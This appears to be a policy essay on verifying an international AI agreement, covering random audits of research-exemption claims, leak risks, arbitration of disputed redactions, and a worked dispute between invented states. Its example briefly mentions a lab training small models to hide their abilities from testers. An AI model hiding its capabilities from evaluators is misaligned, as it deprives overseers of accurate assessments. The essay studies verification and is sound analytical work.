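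Every three months the inspectorate would fix the contents of the log, then use a public random number published after that to choose which claims to read in full. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests a similar draw for a state that limits its missiles without a treaty, in which public random numbers would select the silos that the state must show to be empty and satellites would photograph them. Anyone can repeat such a draw, so a party can't steer inspectors away from a bad file, and the inspectorate can easily answer an accusation that it singled out one country.

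Suppose parties make 200 claims a year and five of them hide violations. If the inspectorate audits 10%, or 20 claims, the chance that it misses all five is

180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197 × 176/196 ≈ 0.59

so it has about a 41% chance of reading at least one of the five. If it audits 25%, or 50 claims, the chance rises to about 77%.

These figures assume that auditors recognise every violation they read. They might not, since a forbidden improvement in training could look like a minor technical step in a long safety report, and few people would know enough to spot it. If auditors recognise only half of the violations they read, the chance of catching at least one falls to about 23% with 20 audits and 49% with 50. This is about as bad as halving the number of audits, so hiring more skilled auditors may help more than auditing more files.

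The chance of catching at least one violation also overstates the risk to each cheat when several states are cheating. A single state hiding all five violations faces the full 77%, but if five states hide one each, each faces only 25%, or 12.5% with the weaker auditors. The chance of detection rises somewhat over time because the deposit preserves old files. If a party renews a claim for three years, with a 25% chance of an audit each year, there is a 58% chance that someone will read it.

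False alarms would be common. If auditors wrongly flagged 5% of the honest claims they read, fifty audits a year would produce two or three false alarms. Even if auditors recognized every dishonest claim they read, they would make only about 1.25 real detections a year on average. Around two-thirds of the alarms would be mistakes, so different people should do a second reading before anyone accuses a government.

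#### 6. An unproven claim suspends the research exemption

If a party missed the deadline, refused an audit or couldn't produce the deposited text, the project would lose its exempt status. Work would stop and its chips would sit idle until the party supplied the proof. This extends the draft's rule for training runs, which a party can't start unless it shows its code.

Suspension follows from the missing proof, whatever the reason, so it isn't a finding of guilt, and the inspectorate wouldn't have to decide whether the claim was a pretext. No party ever has to reveal a secret, because a government that believes a discovery is too dangerous to show even two inspectors can keep it sealed as long as it stops the work.

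Part of the harm from a suspension falls on safety research, which the world would need to end the halt. A slow or hostile inspectorate could delay a rival's best safety project for months by calling every proof inadequate. Limiting the suspension to one project and lifting it as soon as the proof arrives would reduce the damage.

A party that has cheated and already has what it wanted may also be willing to stop. After a suspension, its researchers would still know the method and could continue the work elsewhere. The inspectorate would need to keep track of the people involved for a while, which the draft would allow through interviews and checks on where they work.

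### What if the inspectorate leaks?

An inspectorate with the right to read the most dangerous findings in AI would be one of the world's most attractive targets for espionage. Inspectorates have leaked before. American agencies reportedly used UNSCOM's equipment to spy on Iraq, and the press obtained internal OPCW documents about Douma. A stolen training method would be worse than most leaks because a thief could easily copy it and use it on ordinary AI chips. Scher and colleagues list the leaking of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

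Their draft gives governments another reason to fear inspection, because it allows attacks on AI hardware as a last resort. They note that gathering chips into known sites would make the chips easier to disable. A government could reasonably worry, as Iran does, that inspectors' reports will help someone choose targets.

If this objection were accepted in full, any party could withhold any dangerous information, and the ban on research would be almost impossible to enforce. It makes more sense to ask how much risk the inspectors would add and whether the agreement could reduce it.

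Under the six rules, the inspectorate would have no central archive of dangerous material for hackers to steal, because the text would stay in the party's own safe. A hacker who broke into the inspectorate's headquarters would find fingerprints, which are useless without the text, and the log, which could be useful on its own. The log therefore needs the most protection. Keeping the reading rooms off any network is also wise. The British Prime Minister's Office reported a recent attack on the country's welfare department whose speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it.

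The remaining risk is that inspectors leak what they read. The table compares the chance of catching a violation with the chance of at least one leak in a year, assuming that two inspectors read each audited file.

| Claims audited (of 200) | Catches a violation, perfect auditors | Catches a violation, auditors who recognise half | At least one leak, if each reading carries a 0.1% risk | At least one leak, if each reading carries a 1% risk |
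|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41% | 23% | 4% | 33% |
| 50 | 77% | 49% | 10% | 63% |

The answer depends heavily on the risk per reading, which nobody knows. At 0.1%, 50 audits look worthwhile. At 1%, with auditors who miss half of what they read, the inspectorate would be more likely to leak a secret than to catch a cheat. Most withheld material is probably less dangerous than its owner fears, so many of the leaks would do little harm, but one or two might do a great deal. The calculation also treats each reading as an independent risk, although a single spy could leak every file they read. Spreading the files among more inspectors would limit what one spy could take, but would make it more likely that at least one inspector was a spy.

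If 50 people work on a project, adding two inspectors raises the number who know its secrets by 4%. An inspector may well be a greater risk than an employee, since a foreign government may have nominated them. But the secrets are not very safe to begin with, because 50 people know them, staff in the industry move between companies, and rival states are already spying.

Daley argues that trusting inspectors is not enough to protect information, and that some leakage is unavoidable. His proposal would at least let the inspected party see which files someone opened, what information the inspectorate kept and where it went. If a method did leak, those records would narrow down the suspects, but they can't show what an inspector remembered and later told others.

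The danger of leaks is a good reason to limit the number of copies, readers and audits, and in rare cases to seal a discovery and give up the project. It is a much weaker reason to let a party keep the discovery secret while it continues the work.

The hardest part to negotiate would probably be the exception to the clause that gives the United States and China everything unfiltered. Scher and colleagues included the clause because they expect both governments to insist on judging compliance for themselves. Under the first rule, each government would receive only the inspectors' conclusion about a sealed file from the other's laboratory. Neither is likely to accept that unless it also has a say in who reads the file.

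## Who should decide a disputed redaction under an AI agreement?

An agreement could leave the decision on a disputed redaction to the state that made it, the inspectorate's technical staff, a joint American and Chinese panel, independent arbitrators, or a political council of the parties. A small panel of independent arbitrators looks best, as long as the United States and China both approve its members in advance and it can act within days.

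### Five candidates

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, since no such agreement exists to test them.

| Decider | Access to the full text | Technical competence | Speed | Resistance to leaks | In a deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding state | Complete | High | Immediate | Highest | The redaction stands |
| Technical staff | Good, if the agreement grants it | High | Days | Good with few readers | The director-general decides |
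| US–Chinese panel | Good | High | Days | Poor between rivals | Depends on the default rule |
| Arbitral panel | Good, if the agreement grants it | Depends on who is available | Weeks if standing, years if not | Good with few readers | The majority decides |
| Political council | Usually a summary | Low | Days, or never | Poor | Nothing happens |

The withholding state already has the text and understands it, so letting it decide would expose the text to no new readers. But it would be judging its own case, and its ruling would not reassure the other parties. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues doesn't explicitly give any state this power, but it comes close for the United States and China. Each can veto the technical staff's decisions and block action by the Executive Council, and no rule requires either to stand aside when a complaint concerns its own laboratory.

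The technical staff would be a natural choice, because under Scher and colleagues' draft they already read the code for large training runs. Daley also imagines a technical secretariat, governed jointly by both powers, that compares chip records and asks for managed access when something looks wrong. The staff's weakness is a lack of independence. Under the Scher draft, the Council's members pay for the inspectorate, appoint its director-general for four years and can recall that person at any time. The staff may also have recommended the disputed exemption, in which case they would be reviewing their own recommendation.

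The draft requires an American and a Chinese inspector to approve each large training run, which makes them a kind of joint panel. Daley suggests an "appropriately cleared or jointly trusted panel" to test whether cheats could evade the monitoring. Neither proposal covers redactions. A joint panel would have plenty of expertise, but its members would be reading the secrets their own governments most want. A third country might also object to showing its discoveries to both powers whenever someone disputed a redaction.

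A panel with one member from each side can easily split one to one, so the rule for what happens in a tie matters more than who sits on the panel. The draft contains two opposite rules. If the American and Chinese inspectors disagree about a training run, the run can't start. If the two governments disagree in the Council, the Council takes no action. The first rule is much better for redactions because a party that withholds information risks blocking its own training run, while under the second it loses nothing.

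The draft agreement refers disputes to its Executive Council. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from the institute that published the draft, describes the Council as a possible "neutral arbitrator". It could be neutral in a dispute between two smaller countries, but it is hard to see how it could be neutral about one of its only two members. Scher and colleagues modelled their dispute procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, so no single government can block a decision. Their own Council needs unanimity, so either member can. The Council can invite other parties to its debates and show them sensitive information, but it chooses whom to invite, and they have no vote.

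The chemical convention also lets the parties to a dispute agree to take it to the International Court of Justice. Scher and colleagues mention this in their commentary but include no court or arbitral panel in their draft. One possible reason is that such bodies can be slow. The World Trade Organization took more than two years to rule on Russia's transit restrictions. Another is the difficulty of finding independent experts. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. Most of these people work for American or Chinese companies, though a halt would put some of them out of a job and make them easier to recruit.

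Both problems look manageable if the panel exists before the dispute. The parties could agree on a list of perhaps 30 vetted people, and the United States and China could each strike names from it. For each case, the inspectorate would draw two technical members and a legal chair at random, none of them from the countries involved. The two technical members would read the passage, and the chair would read it only if they disagreed. The panel would decide by majority and would have no power over sanctions.

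A political council could still decide in advance how much uncertainty to accept, for example by setting how sure a panel must be before it finds a violation. It should not decide whether nine particular pages contain a violation. Governments disagreed over a similar question in 1963, when, as Daley recalls, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty that government was willing to accept rather than a result from seismology.

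### Four questions for the panel

The panel needs a test that it can apply in the same way to a friendly government and a hostile one. Four questions would cover most disputes:

1. **Is the material relevant to an obligation?** If the pages concern staff salaries or an unrelated weapon, the state can keep them without proving any danger. A training method is nearly always relevant, because the agreement restricts methods.
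2. **Is the danger specific?** The state should say what a reader could do with the passage that they could not do already, and roughly what else they would need. "It could help bad actors" isn't enough. For an idea hazard, the state would explain this to one panel member in person.
3. **Is there a less restrictive way to show it?** The state might black out a few settings instead of a whole page, or prove compliance from chip records. If it can, it should do that instead.
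4. **Would the withheld part change the compliance finding?** If not, the redaction can stand. If it would, the state can still keep the passage from the public, but not from the panel.

The panel can't answer the fourth question for certain without reading the passage. It would therefore first use the log entry and any evidence the other party has to judge whether the passage *could* change the finding. If it could, the panel has to decide whether to read it.

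Like METR's criteria for reviewing Anthropic's redactions, these questions don't test motive directly, so the panel can rule without knowing what officials were thinking.

### When is reading the passage worth the risk?

Closed review can catch a violation, but it also gives more people the chance to leak a dangerous method. Review is worth its risk when

p × H > q × L

where p is the chance that the passage hides a violation, H is the harm of missing it, q is the chance that the review causes a leak, and L is the harm of the leak.

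Suppose a redacted passage has a 5% chance of hiding a violation, and missing that violation would do 100 units of harm. Skipping the review then has an expected harm of 5 units. If the review has a 1% chance of causing a leak that would do 200 units of harm, its expected harm is 2 units. The panel should therefore read the passage, even though it probably hides no violation and a leak would be twice as bad as a missed violation.

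A less secure panel reverses the result. Suppose each reader adds a 0.5% risk of a leak, so two readers carry a risk of about 1%. If assistants and translators also see the text, bringing the total to eight readers, the risk rises to about 4%. The expected harm from the review is then 8, which is more than 5, so the panel should leave the passage sealed or use fewer readers. The break-even point is a 2.5% chance of a leak.

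The other numbers can change the answer too:

- **Other evidence.** If chip records reduce the chance of a hidden violation from 5% to 1%, skipping the review costs only 1, and reading the passage is no longer worthwhile. The panel should therefore ask for safer evidence first.
- **Skill.** If the readers would recognise only half of the violations they saw, the review would prevent 2.5 units of expected harm rather than 5. That is barely more than the 2 it costs.
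- **Stopping the work.** If the state halts the project, a missed violation does less damage. If H falls to 30, the expected cost of skipping the review is 1.5, and the passage can stay sealed.

The rule is easy to abuse if the withholding state supplies the numbers. A state could claim that a leak would do 2,000 units of harm, which would raise the expected harm of review to 20 and let the state avoid review. The state therefore has an incentive to exaggerate the harm of a leak, while the accuser has an incentive to exaggerate the harm of a missed violation. The panel has to make its own rough estimates instead. When the two sides of the inequality are close, it makes more sense to look for a safer way to read the passage than to trust the arithmetic.

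### A dispute from claim to ruling

A laboratory in Norland, an invented party to the agreement, reports an exempt safety study. It trained 40 small models to hide their abilities, to find out whether testers would notice. Each training run was too small to need approval. The laboratory blacks out nine pages on its training method, and Norland states in the claim log that the method would let others train capable models with much less computation.

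Meridia, another invented party, reads the rest of the report and notices that the models do as well on general tests as models trained with about five times as much computation. It complains that the laboratory is using a safety study to hide prohibited work on efficiency.

Norland answers within the draft's limit of five days. It says that the saving was an accident, and that the laboratory reported it promptly. Meridia isn't satisfied, and on the seventh day a panel takes the case and orders interim measures:

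- The laboratory stops training with the method, but can go on studying the models it already has.
- Inspectors seal the chip records and the code history. The sealed deposit already holds a copy of the nine pages.
- Norland tells the inspectorate if anyone who knows the method moves to another project.
- Meridia stops speculating in public about how the method works, since a good guess would spread it.

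These measures lapse after 30 days unless the panel renews them. Scher and colleagues use the same period for the director-general's emergency changes to the limits on AI, which need the Council's approval to last longer. A deadline matters because the laboratory may be innocent, and without one a rival could stop its work indefinitely just by complaining.

The panel then goes through the four questions. The method is relevant and the danger is specific. Norland offers the chip records as a less restrictive proof, but these show only when the laboratory trained each model and how much computation it used, not what the researchers were trying to learn. A technician who worked on the project can't explain what the last 30 models were for. The nine pages could clearly change the finding, and the technician's answer makes the chance of a violation look much higher than 5%, so the panel orders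 a closed review.

Two readers travel to the laboratory. They confirm that the nine pages match the sealed deposit, then compare them with the record of experiments. The researchers answered the safety question with the first ten models. In the other 30, they varied only the efficiency of training, and they tested those models for general ability rather than for hiding anything.

On the twentieth day the panel rules that both governments were partly right. The danger is real, so the nine pages stay secret from the public and from Meridia. The first 10 training runs were exempt research, but the last 30 were prohibited work. The panel doesn't decide whether Norland blacked out the pages to hide those runs, because the remedy is the same either way. The laboratory must end the work, keep the method sealed and accept auditors on its next safety project.

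#### What the panel publishes

The published ruling is a couple of pages long. It gives the panel's answers to the four questions, what the readers examined, how many runs broke the rules, and why they broke them (the laboratory had stopped testing for hidden abilities). None of this would help anyone copy the method. The ruling doesn't confirm Meridia's estimate of a fivefold saving, because confirming it would tell other laboratories how large a saving was possible.

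The panel also publishes any dissent and says how confident it is. Daley recommends something similar for sensitive tests of a monitoring system, keeping the methods secret but releasing the conclusions and uncertainty ranges. Meridia can question the readers in a closed session about how they reached their conclusion, but not about how the method works.

If the readers had found that all 40 models served the safety study, the laboratory could have resumed work that day. The panel would have published that result just as prominently, and Meridia could not have complained about the same pages again without new evidence.

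#### If Norland defies the ruling

If Norland restarts the work, the inspectorate can suspend the project's exemption and require the laboratory to switch off its chips. But Norland might keep inspectors out or move the work to chips they don't know about, so the next steps have to work without its cooperation. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the inspectorate must approve every transfer of AI chips, so it could block any more from going to Norland. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as tougher inspections or the loss of access to other parties' markets. The Council could add its own penalties.

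Norland could respond by leaving the agreement, as North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which a departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters, but a government that has just defied a ruling may well ignore that rule too.

The draft's most dangerous gap is in its rules on force, which let a single party attack AI facilities as a last resort, without waiting for a ruling, if it has "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, but the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The agreement should state that neither a refusal to show a passage nor a ruling about one is by itself credible evidence of this kind, because a party could be hiding a violation that is very far from superintelligence, such as thirty small training runs.

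### What if the great powers accept no judge?

Norland is a small country, and a ruling against the United States or China would be much harder to enforce. Both would probably refuse to accept a binding judge. China rejected a 2016 arbitral ruling on its claims in the South China Sea, and the United States rejected the trade rulings against its steel tariffs. A method that multiplies the value of a country's AI chips could matter far more than either dispute. Daley points out that if a lead in AI could bring lasting dominance, the leading country would have little incentive even to accept monitoring.

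Diplomacy between the United States and China on AI is at a much earlier stage. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). By mid-November, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They are therefore probably not close to choosing arbitrators.

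This is a strong objection to binding rulings, but a panel could still be useful without them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats verification and enforcement as separate jobs, citing the IAEA, which checks compliance and refers apparent violations to governments. A panel could likewise read the redacted passage, publish a finding and let each government decide how to respond.

A non-binding finding could clear an innocent party, which may be the best reason for a great power to take part. If China accused an American laboratory, Washington's denial would persuade few people in Beijing, but a finding by experts China had approved might persuade some. Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines in the hope that parties would wait for a ruling before using force, and even a non-binding ruling might persuade them to wait.

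Other countries could act on the finding too. TSMC in Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. The Dutch government cannot check a secret American or Chinese training method itself, but it could consider an independent finding when deciding whether to license an export. That would put some pressure even on the United States or China, though both could press smaller countries to ignore the finding.

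Either power could also enforce a finding against the other by refusing to approve the other's next large training run until it had dealt with the finding. Such a refusal would look like ordinary obstruction without a finding, which lets the refusing country point to a specific violation and say what would end the dispute.

This process depends on the accused power letting the panel read the passage. If it refuses, the panel can report only that it could not tell whether the redaction was justified, and the rival would probably start withholding its own material in return. The threat to block training runs also has no effect on experiments too small to need approval.
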